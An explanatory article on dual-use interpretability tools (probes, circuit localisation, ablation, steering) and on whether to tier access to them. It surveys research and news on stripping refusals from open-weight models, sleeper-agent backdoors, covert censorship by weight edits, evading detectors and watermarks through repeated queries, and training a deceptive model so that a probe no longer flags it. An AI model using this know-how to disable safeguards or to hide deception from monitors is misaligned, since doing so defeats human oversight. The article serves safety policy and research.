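# Tiered access to AI safety tools: public detection, authenticated research and partner-only intervention

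## What do detection, circuit-localisation and ablation tools do?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and scores every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Developers write the training procedure, but training sets the billions of numbers that determine the model's behaviour, and nobody can work out that behaviour by reading the numbers as a programmer would read ordinary code. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what goes on inside these models. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists among the field's aims monitoring AI systems for signs of dangerous behaviour and modifying their internals to change how they behave.

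A detection tool tests whether a model or its output has a given property, without changing the model. A circuit-localisation tool finds the internal parts of a model responsible for a behaviour. An intervention tool changes the behaviour by acting on the model's internals. The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching a part off.

These tools are dual-use, meaning they can serve protection or research but also harm. Someone who can find and switch off a model's habit of flattering its users could also look for its trained habit of refusing harmful requests. That worry has led to a proposal for tiered access, in which anyone could use detection tools, researchers whose identity and purpose have been checked could use localisation tools, and only a few partner organisations bound by contract could use intervention tools.

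### Weights, activations and components

A model's weights are numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, so they change with the input.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which compute in layers. Each layer has a set of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, which transforms the information at each position separately. Many localisation tools rank these components. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how every component reads from a shared running total and adds its own output to it, so the total at any layer equals the initial encoding of the text plus everything the components have added up to that point. This lets an investigator remove or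 replace one component's contribution and then run the rest of the model.

A circuit is the set of components that together cause a particular behaviour. The working assumption is that a behaviour has a tidy circuit, but Sharkey and colleagues point out that networks do not divide naturally into heads and neurons, since a single neuron or head often responds to several unrelated things. Some newer tools therefore work with features, which are patterns spread across many neurons, instead of whole components.

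### Detecting a behaviour

An investigation normally begins with whether the behaviour occurs at all, and when. Some detection tools take only the model's text as input. A probe takes its activations. The investigator collects activations from inputs with known labels, say true and false statements, and trains a small classifier to separate the two groups. In its simplest form the probe computes

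$$\text{score} = w \cdot h + b$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one place in the model, $w$ is a list of the same length that the probe learned in training, the dot means "multiply matching entries and add up the results", and $b$ is a constant. A score above some threshold raises a flag.

A probe's false-positive rate is the share of cases without the target behaviour that it flags, and its false-negative rate is the share of cases with the behaviour that it misses. Raising the threshold for a flag reduces false positives but increases misses. Interpreting either rate requires knowing how rare the behaviour is. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 conversations, 100 contain deception. A probe with a false-negative rate of 10% and a false-positive rate of 2% would catch 90 of those 100 but also flag 198 of the 9,900 honest conversations, so fewer than a third of its 288 flags would be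 correct.

Probes can detect some behaviours very accurately. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by MacDiarmid and colleagues on a "sleeper agent", a model with a hidden backdoor, which behaved normally when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and followed a dangerous policy when it gave 2024. The team built its probe without any examples of the trigger or the harmful behaviour, using generic contrasts such as "yes" and "no" answers to a question about whether the assistant was doing something dangerous. The probe's score separated triggered from ordinary inputs with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input outscored a randomly chosen ordinary one more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid's team attributed this to a gap between the two groups of activations so wide that many different directions would have separated them. The gap may be smaller for behaviours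 that nobody deliberately trained into a model.

A probe cannot show that the information it detects causes the model's behaviour. Activations can contain information that no later layer uses, and a probe may detect something that merely correlates with the property of interest. Researchers therefore train the same kind of probe on random labels. If it does nearly as well there, its accuracy on the real labels owes more to its own flexibility than to anything in the model. Barez and colleagues recommend probes for auditing, early detection and suggesting hypotheses, but warn against basing any claim about mechanism on them alone. Correlation is enough for an alarm, but to learn which part of the model is responsible, an investigator has to change something in the model and observe the effect.

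### Locating the cause

Activation patching is the basic method. Take the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". The investigator runs the model on this sentence and records the margin by which the score for "Mary" exceeds the score for "John". The investigator then runs the model on the same sentence with different names and stores every component's activation. Next, the investigator runs the original sentence again, but replaces one component's activation with the one stored from the altered sentence. If the margin for "Mary" collapses, that component carried information the answer depended on. Repeating the swap for each component ranks the components by how much they affect the margin.

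One run per component is affordable in a small model. But investigators often want to test the connections between components as well, and there are far more of those. Attribution patching replaces all these separate runs with an estimate:

$$s \approx (h - h') \cdot \frac{\partial M}{\partial h}$$

Here $s$ is the component's importance, meaning how much a real swap would lower the output measure $M$ (in the example, the margin for "Mary"). The component's activation is $h$ on the clean input and $h'$ on the altered one. The last term is the gradient, taken at the clean input. For each number in $h$, it gives the rate at which $M$ rises as that number rises.

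Suppose an activation consists of two numbers, with $h = (2.0,\ 0.5)$ and $h' = (0.5,\ 1.0)$, and the gradient is $(0.8,\ 0.4)$. The difference $h - h'$ is $(1.5,\ -0.5)$. Multiplying entry by entry and adding gives $1.5 \times 0.8 + (-0.5) \times 0.4 = 1.0$. So the formula predicts that swapping in the altered activation would cut the margin by 1.0, say from 3.0 to 2.0. An actual swap might cut it to 1.6, because the gradient is the slope at one point, and the slope can change between $h$ and $h'$.

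Accepting that error saves a great deal of computing, because one backward pass gives all the gradients, and two forward runs and that backward pass are enough to score every connection. Edge attribution patching (EAP) scores a connection by multiplying the difference in the sending component's output between the two forward runs by the gradient at the receiving component's input. EAP-IG reduces the error by averaging the gradient at several points on the straight line between the altered and clean activations. EAP-GP instead averages along a path that adapts to the model's responses.

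### Intervening

Suppose researchers are studying a model's habit of writing formally. If ablating a few heads makes its prose casual and leaves its other abilities intact, those heads were necessary for the formality.

The crude way to turn a component off is to set its output to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, got noisy results that way, perhaps because later components rely on the output's usual average value. They instead replaced the output with its average over similar sentences with unrelated names, which removes the information about which name appeared but keeps the information that some name did.

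Steering leaves every component running and adds a vector to the model's activations. To steer a model towards formal prose, the investigator averages the activations at one layer over formal texts and subtracts the average over casual texts to get this vector, $v$. While the model writes, the software replaces each activation $h$ at that layer with $h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength; a negative $\alpha$ steers towards casual prose. A vector that works for one model or task may fail for another, and it may also change traits other than the intended one.

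Weight editing changes the model's stored numbers. The best-known methods rewrite a single fact, such as which city a museum is in, by making a small calculated change to the weights of an MLP block. The edit is saved in the model file and included in any later copies, whereas steering ends when the investigator's code stops running alongside the model.

The three kinds of tool overlap. Activation patching is itself a temporary intervention, made for measurement. The list $w$ inside a linear probe can serve as a steering direction $v$, so anyone who has the model's weights can also use a published probe as a rough steering tool. The code also often comes as one package. *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a library under a licence that forbids some harmful uses. It offers thirteen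 ways of finding a circuit, several tests of the result, and seven modules that apply it, including steering, knowledge editing, pruning (the removal of less important parts) and a probe for false statements. Any line between the research and partner tiers would put some parts of such a library in one tier and some in the other.

### Mary, John and GPT-2 Small

The sentence about the drink comes from the most closely studied circuit in the field. The task is indirect-object identification: of the two names, give the one that is not the subject of the last clause. Wang and colleagues took GPT-2 Small, a model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, and worked backwards from its output by patching. In 99.3% of 100,000 examples the model scored the right name above the wrong one. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of only 79.7%, presumably because the right name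 there had to beat every other word as well.)

"Interpretability in the Wild" examines how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and traces this behaviour to 26 attention heads in seven classes. Some heads detect that "John" has occurred twice. The S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the repeated name, and the name-mover heads copy the remaining name to the output. Surprisingly, when the researchers switched off the name movers, other heads that had been inactive took over the copying. An ablation can therefore leave a behaviour intact even when it disables the parts that normally produce it.

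With a circuit this well mapped, one can check a localisation tool against an answer key. Seth and colleagues ran six methods on GPT-2 Small, with 256 examples for finding the circuit and 256 for testing it, and compared each method's 15 top-ranked components with a list of 15 known heads. They also measured how much of the behaviour each circuit reproduced on its own:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{y_{\text{circuit}} - y_{\text{altered}}}{y_{\text{clean}} - y_{\text{altered}}}$$

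where $y$ is the margin for the right name, given by the full model on clean input, by the full model on altered input, or by the model with only the circuit intact. A value of 1 means full recovery. For the patching test, everything outside the circuit received activations from the altered run; for the ablation test, everything outside it went to zero.

| Method | How it works | Recovery, patching | Recovery, ablation | Known heads found (of 15) | Time (seconds) |
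|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | Difference times gradient | 1.00 | 0.88 | 9 | 66 |
| EAP-IG | Same, gradient averaged on a straight line | 1.00 | 0.70 | 9 | 87 |
| EAP-GP | Same, gradient averaged on a bent path | 1.00 | 0.22 | 10 | 140 |
| ACDC | Removes connections one at a time | 0.21 | 0.04 | 2 | 3,322 |
| IBCircuit | Learns which components it can mask | 0.49 | 0.71 | 5 | 63 |
| CD-T | Splits activations into relevant and irrelevant parts | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0 | 25 |

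The three gradient methods found 60 to 67% of the known heads. CD-T reproduced the behaviour about as well as any of them and found none. Twelve of its top 15 components were MLP blocks, and the three heads among them were not on the list. (ACDC's poor showing comes, according to Seth and colleagues, from forcing its result into a fixed size and not from the search itself.)

The experiment does not establish that CD-T discovered a second, equally real mechanism. The answer key contains only attention heads. Wang and colleagues had set the MLP blocks aside, although they noticed that removing all of them after the first layer destroyed the ability, so a method that ranks MLP blocks highly is not obviously wrong. The key itself is also open to dispute, since it had 26 heads in the original study and has 15 here. The circuit that passed the recovery tests was probably much larger than 15 components.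 Elsewhere in the paper, the same setting keeps 70% of a model's components, which for GPT-2 Small would be about 109 out of 156. A circuit that size could include every known head at a lower rank and still count as having found none. The comparison also used only one random seed.

Even so, the result should lower confidence in a localisation tool that comes with only one good score. Reproducing a behaviour does not show which components produce it. The two recovery tests also disagree, with EAP-GP getting the maximum score on patching but 0.22 on ablation. An experiment on refusal in the same paper shows a similar split. *Necessary, Decodable and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It requires further matched tests before a component is assigned a role, even if the component matters to the behaviour, carries decodable information and responds to ablation.

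A good recovery score also doesn't reliably predict what happens when someone acts on the circuit. In another experiment, Seth and colleagues pruned 30% of a three-billion-parameter Llama model, using ten different rankings to choose what to remove, and tested the pruned models on yes-or-no questions. The better a ranking had done on the patching test, the less accuracy the pruned model tended to keep (a rank correlation of −0.78). Pruning with EAP-IG retained 57% of the original accuracy, compared with 52% when components were removed at random. This result comes from one model and one task, and the relationship changed sign on other tasks. A careful user would run several localisation methods, look for the components on which they agree, and then measure the effect of the intervention itself. All this evidence comes from models far smaller than those companies now sell.

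### Open-weight and hosted models

Probes, patching, ablation and steering all require access to a model's activations, and weight editing requires access to its weights. Whether someone can use these tools depends first on how the developer released the model.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it and modify it, and anyone with the skill and equipment can use every tool described above on its internals. Equipment is a real limit. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues observe in *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) that experiments inside the largest models require expensive hardware and complex engineering that most researchers cannot manage. Free software reduces the skill needed. For example, Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) introduced a public library for popular open-weight models that draws graphs of the internal steps behind an output.

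A hosted model stays on its developer's computers. Customers send text and get text back, so they can run a detector on the output but cannot patch or ablate any part of the model. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) notes that its localisation method requires the weights and activations, and so gives no new way to attack a closed model.

That leaves outside safety researchers short of access as well. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) attributes the closed release of leading models to commercial concerns and fear of misuse, and looks for ways to give outsiders enough access for safety work. Structured access is a middle course in which people use a system through a controlled service instead of receiving a copy. The service can offer more than text. A developer could let an approved researcher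 run a probe or a patching experiment on its servers, and could record each request, without releasing the weights.

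## How can a tool for finding and changing model behaviour be misused?

A localisation tool works the same way whatever behaviour the user studies. Seth and colleagues, who built the CircuitKIT library, write that "circuit localization is symmetric". Someone who gives the tool examples of refusal instead of formal prose gets back the components behind refusal, and can then try to protect or disable them.

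The argument assumes that refusal depends on parts of the model that a tool can find, and that changing those parts can raise refusal as well as lower it. Safety researchers usually want to raise it. In *C-ΔΘ*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) restricted their weight edits to a circuit they had located, to add refusal for chosen categories of harm. They compared methods over 30 combinations of model and category, counting how many harmful prompts each edited model refused and how many benign ones it refused by mistake. One rival method matched theirs on harmful prompts only by also refusing more than 22% of benign ones.

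Seth and colleagues describe *C-ΔΘ* as removing refusal. This is presumably a slip, since Pratinav Seth worked on both papers and *C-ΔΘ* scores more refusal of harmful prompts as better. The slip is easy to make because the same kind of edit can either add or remove refusal.

Making a model's refusals last and removing them may not be equally hard. A developer who wants refusals to last has to guard against every change a later user might make, while an attacker needs only one change that works and doesn't have to understand why it works. But an attacker, unlike the developer, has the model's weights only if the developer released them or someone stole them.

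### Weakening refusals

People can cheaply remove refusals from open-weight models, and this misuse has by far the most evidence. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a study, led by the university and the non-profit FAR.AI, in which researchers got past the safeguards of all 21 open-weight models they tested.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, tried to count the models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, that had been modified to refuse less. By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, with about 43.1 million downloads. He searched for keywords in names, tags and descriptions, and since the keywords included "roleplay", the count probably includes some models that nobody had modified in this way. One person may also download the same model many times, so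 there may be far fewer users than downloads. However, the download total leaves out 837 repositories that had no download figures. For comparison, Hugging Face then held more than two million models, and a single popular unmodified one had 38.4 million downloads.

Five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads and twenty supplied 85.8%. Most of these accounts seemed to belong to individuals or small teams. More than half the models came in a file format designed for consumer hardware.

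Sokhansanj also tested whether the modifications worked by giving 50 unsafe requests, on subjects such as election disinformation and criminal instruction, to 20 modified models and five unmodified ones. The modified models complied fully or partially with 80.0% of the requests on average, against 19.2% for the unmodified ones. He had picked the 20 partly because they looked modified, so the 80% should not be applied to all 8,608. The test did not check whether the answers would have helped a criminal.

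Other counts differ because they cover different things. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) traced how models derive from one another and from harmful training data, and found more than 11,000 models, one with over 19 million installs. A public-radio report carried by WYSU (2026) looked at a single modification technique. Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models modified that way in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Some of that tenfold rise may reflect the label becoming more popular, but relabelling is unlikely to explain all of it.

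The technique behind the 6,000 models grew out of published studies of how models represent refusal, as Sokhansanj notes, and according to WYSU, models made with it now outnumber those modified by other means. This is the best evidence that the symmetry argument describes something real, since people used research on where refusal comes from to remove it. However, Sokhansanj also describes approaches that require no knowledge of a model's internals, so the research probably sped up a practice that would have existed without it.

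In September 2026 Gizmodo reported on a company offering a version of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, with its refusals removed. According to SC Media, customers can use the company's models through a web browser, which means they need little skill or equipment and no longer have to download a model. The company presents the service as a help to cyber defenders, who sometimes need to reproduce an attack that an ordinary model would refuse to discuss, but it would suit attackers equally well. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research finding that cybercriminals increasingly build malicious services on such models. It is much harder to establish how much crime would have been impossible without these models, rather than just more difficult.

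### Planting hidden behaviour and covert censorship

A second worry is that someone could plant a behaviour in a model and pass the model on. The sleeper agent with the 2024 trigger, which researchers made deliberately, shows that a model can carry a planted behaviour. Circuit tools might offer another way to plant one. CircuitKIT includes modules for rewriting one stored fact or a batch of them, so a distributor could in principle insert a few false claims into an otherwise ordinary model and upload the copy under a name that sounds trustworthy.

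That is an inference from what the tools can do, and it should carry less weight than the counts of modified models. Planting a policy that waits for a trigger also takes more work than changing a fact. Changing a museum's location in a model alters one association, whereas a useful backdoor has to activate on its trigger, change the model's behaviour across many kinds of request, and have no effect when the trigger is absent.

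Researchers have demonstrated the main capability needed for covert censorship, at least in the laboratory. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) switched off selected rows in the weight matrices of four instruction-tuned models (models trained to follow requests). Each row produces one number in a layer's output. The models began refusing requests about hate and crime, but they stayed fluent and mostly went on answering benign requests. Switching off the same number of random rows in each layer left refusal close to its original level, so the effect depended on which rows were chosen.

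The purpose here was protective, but the procedure is not specific to hate or crime, and a censor could try it on topics such as a protest movement or an opposition party. The edit required no retraining and produced a standard model file that loads and runs as usual, so someone who downloaded the file would see no obvious sign of the change.

Eswar and colleagues did not test political topics, and their experiment is not evidence that any government or company has censored a model this way. A censor may have little reason to use this method, since a developer can train its own model to avoid a subject, and users can see when a model refuses to answer. Slanting the answers would be harder to notice but would require a subtler edit than the one in the experiment. Circuit tools would be most useful to an outsider who has a copy of someone else's model and cannot afford much training.

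### CircuitKIT's refusal experiment

Seth and colleagues support their remark about symmetry with an experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. They started with 334 records of harmful and benign requests with yes-or-no answers. Their method compares activations position by position, so the harmful and benign halves of a pair must have the same number of tokens. This requirement ruled out 69 records and left 265.

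Refusal was measured as the model's score for "No" minus its score for "Yes". In the intact model, this margin is high for harmful requests and lower for benign ones, and the difference between the two is the refusal gap. EAP-IG, the gradient method that averages along a straight line, found a circuit of 256 out of 364 components. Finding and testing the circuit took four and a half minutes.

In the patching test, the components outside the circuit received activations from benign requests. The circuit recovered 85% of the refusal gap, scoring 1.71 times as high as a random selection of the same size. Although this made the circuit seem responsible for refusal, it favoured compliance in the ablation test, where the other 108 components were set to zero. The margin on harmful requests fell to −1.55, meaning that "Yes" outscored "No". That was lower than the intact model's margin for benign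 requests by 2.61 times the refusal gap.

Seth and colleagues kept the refusal circuit and switched off everything else. They did not switch off the circuit itself to see whether refusals disappeared, so the experiment does not directly show that a person who has located refusal can remove it, which the symmetry argument needs. It is better evidence for a different danger. A company that wants a smaller model might keep the components its tool associates with refusal, discard others, and end up with a model that complies instead of refusing.

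Seth and colleagues published the measurement that reveals this problem because, in their view, practitioners could also use it to tell when a change had gone too far. If the score had been limited to the range from 0 to 1, the ablation test would have scored zero and the reversal would have been hidden.

But the reversal may have little to do with refusal. Setting 30% of a model's components to zero is a drastic change, and Eswar and colleagues discuss the known objection that removing parts can put a network into states it never encountered in training, so the resulting behaviour may reflect general damage. CircuitKIT's own results include a similar reversal on the harmless task of completing the sentence about Mary and John. Ablating one method's circuit in a one-billion-parameter Llama model changed the margin from 1.69 to −0.57. The ablated model favoured the wrong name, but that is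 not evidence that the intact model had a hidden preference for it.

The experiment was also limited to one model and one random seed, and the researchers did not repeat the search on fresh samples of data. They measured the model's preference between two words but did not have it write a reply to a harmful request. The circuit they found includes 70% of the model, so it does not locate refusal precisely. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) explains why narrowing such a circuit down is hard. Proving that no smaller circuit would work requires testing every subset, which means 8,192 subsets for a circuit with 13 connections and $2^{400}$ for one with 400. By the same calculation, the refusal circuit's 256 components have $2^{256}$ subsets, and even checking every pair of components would take 32,640 tests.

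As precautions, the team published no models with components already removed, made the steering, editing and fine-tuning modules load only on explicit request, and prohibited, in the licence, uses that degrade the safety behaviour of deployed models. These barriers are modest, because a user can load a module with one line of code and the licence deters only people who care about complying with it. Seth and colleagues also state that the library contains no harmful prompts, but this seems to contradict their appendix, according to which a file of 334 harmful and benign requests ships with the library.

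### From locating a behaviour to controlling it

Giving researchers localisation tools but reserving intervention tools for partners makes sense if being able to locate a behaviour is far from being able to control it. The main evidence for this gap is Seth and colleagues' pruning experiment, in which pruning by the rankings that better explained the behaviour tended to leave a worse model.

Among the circuit methods, pruning by IBCircuit's ranking kept 98.6% of the original accuracy on yes-or-no questions, EAP-GP's kept 92.7%, and CD-T's kept 50.2%, slightly less than random removal did. A standard pruning criterion that doesn't use circuits gave the best result.

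The correlation of −0.78 deserves only moderate confidence. Its p-value is 0.010, so if the two scores were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about once in a hundred tries. But the full audit covered two models on two tasks, and this seems to be the combination with the strongest effect. Adjusting for the four combinations raises the p-value to about 0.04.

Two further experiments in the paper complicate the findings. The first reduced the numerical precision of the model's less important parts to save memory. The patching score had no significant relationship with the outcome, while the ablation score predicted it fairly well (a correlation of 0.73 over nine rankings). The second trained only the 30% of parameters ranked most important. Averaged over 16 combinations of ranking and model, this gave the same accuracy as training a random 30%. Seth and colleagues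 explain that pruning removes components permanently, so a mistake in the ranking does irreparable damage, whereas the fine-tuning result depended on how many parameters were frozen and hardly at all on which ones.

The evidence suggests that explaining a behaviour is not a reliable way to change it, so not every localisation tool is nearly as sensitive as an intervention tool. But an attacker can sometimes change a behaviour without explaining it correctly. Eswar and colleagues found that two attribution methods picked largely different rows and that both sets installed refusal. A researcher who wants to explain how refusal works would have to resolve that disagreement, but someone who only wants the effect could use either set.

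An attacker with the weights can also try several rankings, test each modified model and keep the one that works, so a weak link between explaining and controlling a behaviour only wastes some computing time. Pruning for accuracy on yes-or-no questions is very different from weakening refusal, and none of these experiments measured how much a circuit map helps with weakening refusal.

A more awkward problem with separating the tiers is that researchers need to intervene on a model to check whether their maps of where a behaviour is located are accurate. Eswar and colleagues tested whether rankings that stay the same from one data sample to the next are more trustworthy. The most stable ranking was the least accurate about causes, and using it to install refusal reduced refusal. Someone allowed to locate behaviour but not to intervene would have had a reproducible map and no way to discover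 that it was wrong. A developer who followed that map to strengthen a model's safeguards could weaken them by accident.

These results give some support to treating intervention as the more sensitive capability, but not to a research tier that excludes it altogether. A more defensible rule would distinguish temporary changes, made to take a measurement, from lasting changes that the researcher can keep. The developer of a hosted model can enforce this rule by returning only the scores and not the altered model. This does not work for open-weight models, because anyone can download a copy and alter it.

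## Does a public detector help people evade it?

Running a public detector helps people evade it, even if they learn only whether it raises a flag. How much it helps depends on whether the developer publishes the verdict, the score behind it, or the detector itself. The argument for putting detection tools in the public tier is that they don't change the model.

With only a yes-or-no verdict, an evader can submit a file, alter it if the detector flags it, and submit it again. With a score, the evader can also see whether an alteration helped. Suppose a detector flags anything above 0.80, and two versions of a file score 0.97 and 0.83. Both are flagged, but the evader can see from the scores that the second nearly passed. Someone with a copy of the detector can run as many tests as their computer allows without the developer ever learning of them.

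Probes are a partial exception. Since a probe works only on a model's activations, publishing one mostly helps people who have that model's weights.

In *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) studied detectors for synthetic media, meaning images, video and audio that AI has made or altered. They argued that the more accessible a detector becomes, the more easily people can evade it. After consulting ten people from newsrooms, technology companies, research and human-rights work, they described five levels of detector exposure.

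| What the owner exposes | What outsiders can do | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (private use) | They may not even know the detector exists | Hardest to evade on purpose, but still weak on kinds of media missing from its training |
| A controlled service | Approved users get limited checks, which the owner can withdraw | Trusted parties can share results without greatly weakening the detector |
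| The design, without trained weights | Rebuild it, if they have the data, skill and computing power | Evasion may take much more effort than with trained weights |
| Unlimited checks | Test as many versions as they like | Determined evaders eventually get through |
| The trained detector | Run it privately and study it | Any determined evader can hide what it looks for |

These are expert judgements, not measurements, but the order is informative because a website with unlimited checks counts as more exposed than a paper that fully describes the detector's design. A company can also reveal verdicts without publishing any tool. If a social network labels synthetic videos on upload, anyone can test a video by posting it. Leibowicz and colleagues point out that a delayed response reveals less, especially if it doesn't identify the post that caused it. A platform that only counts synthetic videos,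 without acting on them, reveals nothing.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose a detector misses a share $m$ of the altered versions of a file, and each version's chance of passing is independent of the others. The probability that at least one of $n$ versions passes is

$$P = 1 - (1 - m)^n$$

With $m = 0.02$ and $n = 50$, this gives $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. Someone with 50 tries will therefore, more often than not, evade a detector that catches 98% of versions. With 149 tries, the chance of evasion reaches 95%.

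An evader needs $1/m$ tries on average, which is 50 in this example. Leibowicz and colleagues make the same calculation for a detector that is 99.9% accurate and find that an evader would need 1,000 variations on average to beat it. Software could submit that many very quickly to a service that doesn't limit queries.

A limit of ten checks a day slows the evader considerably, and it helps much more when the detector is already good. Against the detector that misses 2%, the evader has an 18% chance of success on the first day and needs five days to reach 64%. Against one that misses 0.1%, the chance is 1% on the first day, and the 1,000 tries needed on average take 100 days, by which time a false news video may be worthless.

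However, a limit applies to each account, and someone with a hundred accounts could make the 1,000 tries in a day. Requiring users to sign in means each extra account takes some effort to create. It also creates a record of each account's checks, so the operator can look for suspicious patterns and close accounts. Sign-in doesn't stop someone who steals an account. Leibowicz and colleagues imagine a state agency that uses a reporter's password to check whether a planned campaign would pass the detector. The operator notices the jump in traffic and locks the account, but the agency already has some answers.

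The 64% can be too high or too low because real tries are not independent. Versions of one file resemble each other, so a detector that catches the first may catch the rest for the same reason. Suppose the detector catches every version of half of all files and misses 4% of versions of the other half. The average miss rate is still 2%, but the chance of success in fifty tries falls to about 44%. In the extreme case, where all versions of a file pass or fail together, the chance stays at 2% however often the evader tries. However, an evader who learns from each answer can do better than the formula predicts, particularly if the service returns scores.

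### SynthID Detector and image matching

Google moved SynthID detection from a waiting list to public access during 2025. SynthID is a watermark, an imperceptible signal that a separate program adds to AI-generated media, and the detector looks for that signal rather than for flaws in the picture. In May 2025, *SynthID Detector* (Kohli, 2025) invited journalists, media professionals and researchers to join the waiting list. That November, *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* (Kohli and Richardson, 2025) announced that everyone could check images through Google's chatbot.

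The separate detector opened to the public on 7 October 2026, according to Mynavi News' *AI生成コンテンツの“透かし”をWebで確認 Google「SynthID Detector」一般公開* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* says the wider release followed testing with journalists and media professionals, and that the detector also recognises media from OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao, with Apple to follow.

Google lets the public check files for its SynthID watermark but has not released the detector itself. Engadget's *How to use Google's SynthID AI detection website* reports that users must sign in with a Google, OpenAI or Apple account and get around ten checks a day. A Google spokesperson reportedly told Ars Technica, a technology news site, that the limit is meant to stop people from using the results to work out how to remove the watermark. Google's chatbot has a similar quota of about ten images, ten videos and ten audio files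 in any 24 hours, according to the company's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*. People may be able to get more checks by using several tools, since OpenAI also runs one that detects SynthID watermarks.

The public version also gives less detail about images than the 2025 portal did. The portal highlighted the areas of an image most likely to carry the watermark, which could have shown an evader partial progress, much as a score does. Now users learn only whether an image has the watermark. For video and audio, Mynavi News reports that the detector still shows which segments carry it, but Engadget describes a yes-or-no answer for every kind of file. It is unclear whether Google removed the highlighting to hinder evasion.

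It is too early to know whether public access has led to more evasion. People were already trying to evade the detector when access still required joining a waiting list. The European Broadcasting Union's EBU Spotlight reported that internet users had built tools that they claimed could remove SynthID watermarks, though their claims are weak evidence that the tools work.

Google's engineers expected attacks of this kind. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) call perfect security impossible and aim instead to make outside attacks too expensive to carry out at scale. They see the least risk when Google alone runs the system, more when other companies use it as a service, and the most when anyone can download it. Google can update the detector when it learns of a new attack, but it can't recall watermarks already in circulation. Mynavi News reports that Google has now marked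 more than 180 billion images and videos, so a weakness in the watermark could persist in a vast number of files.

Someone could also forge the watermark on a genuine photograph to make people dismiss it as fake. To guard against this, Gowal and colleagues suggest a second check, in which the image must match a database of fingerprints of images that Google's models have produced. A forger would then have to defeat both checks.

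A negative result can also mislead people. Google tells users on its help page that if the chatbot finds no watermark, Google AI did not make the image, yet it acknowledges on the same page that the watermark may not survive many alterations. Search Engine Journal's *Google Opens Its SynthID Watermark Detector To The Public* quotes a more careful warning from the detector's own site that "no signal is completely robust". Someone who removes the watermark can present the negative result as evidence that a fake is real, and that evidence is more persuasive when the detector is widely known and trusted.

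Fingerprints have been used for longer against child-abuse images. Investigators compute a short code, called a hash, from each confirmed image, and online platforms compare the codes of new uploads with a list of these hashes. Organisations that run these systems, including Microsoft with its PhotoDNA tool, have restricted them to vetted companies, charities and police. Even a public tool that reported only whether an image matched would be dangerous, because an offender could use it to learn which images investigators already know. The public would also gain very little from access, because almost nobody outside the vetted organisations has a legitimate reason to check an image of child abuse, whereas many people have good reason to check whether a news photograph is synthetic.

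### Training a model against a known detector

A developer can defeat a detector unintentionally. Suppose a company finds that its model sometimes deceives users, so it trains the model to score lower on a deception probe. The score will fall if the model stops deceiving, but also if it keeps deceiving and represents the deception in a form the probe does not detect.

For example, take a probe with $w = (1, 0)$ and $b = 0$, so that its score is the first number in an activation and the second has no effect. Before training, honest answers give $(0.5,\ 1)$ and deceptive ones give $(3,\ 1)$, so they score 0.5 and 3. After training, honest answers are unchanged but deceptive ones give $(0.5,\ 3)$. Both kinds score 0.5, although the second number now differs between them. A developer who looked only at the probe would wrongly conclude that the model had stopped being deceptive.

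Makers of synthetic media use detectors to improve their generators. One common method trains an image generator against a second network that tries to tell its output from real pictures, and the two improve together. Leibowicz and colleagues describe a hypothetical researcher who trains a generator that beats every published detector and releases her code. People who use the code for harmless videos then evade the detectors without trying to, and propagandists can use it too.

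Training a model can break a probe even when the training doesn't target the probe. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. Their training never used the probe, but the probe's mean AUROC across four models fell to 0.376 on subjects outside its own training data. Guessing would give 0.5, so the probe ranked cases backwards more often than not, although results varied widely between models.

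*The Truth Was Never Gone* offers an explanation for such reversals. When a question has only two possible answers, a lie is the exact opposite of the truth, so a probe that has learned to track the answer the model is supposed to give will be wrong whenever the model is supposed to lie. In the paper's tests, probes trained only on examples where the model complied scored near zero at the final layer. Probes trained on both compliant and deceptive examples scored 1.000 there, even on a model that had been trained with rewards to answer falsely and did so in every trial evaluated. The model still carried the information about truth, but the original probes had learned to track something else. A developer can fix this by retraining the probe, but only with examples of the deception it is meant to catch.

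A probe's design also affects how easily it can be evaded. In an adversarial study by Gupta and Jenner (2025), which the same paper cites, detectors that judge one token at a time became highly vulnerable, while two designs that combine evidence across tokens stayed robust.

A developer can train a model against its own detector whether or not the detector is public. Publishing the detector lets every other developer do the same, and gives them a reason to if customers or regulators adopt it as a standard test. The obvious precaution is to keep a second detector out of training and use it only for checking. If training lowers the score on the public detector but not on the private one, the developer has probably taught the model to pass the public test. This works only while the second detector stays private, so even a policy of public detection needs some private detectors.

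### Kerckhoffs's principle

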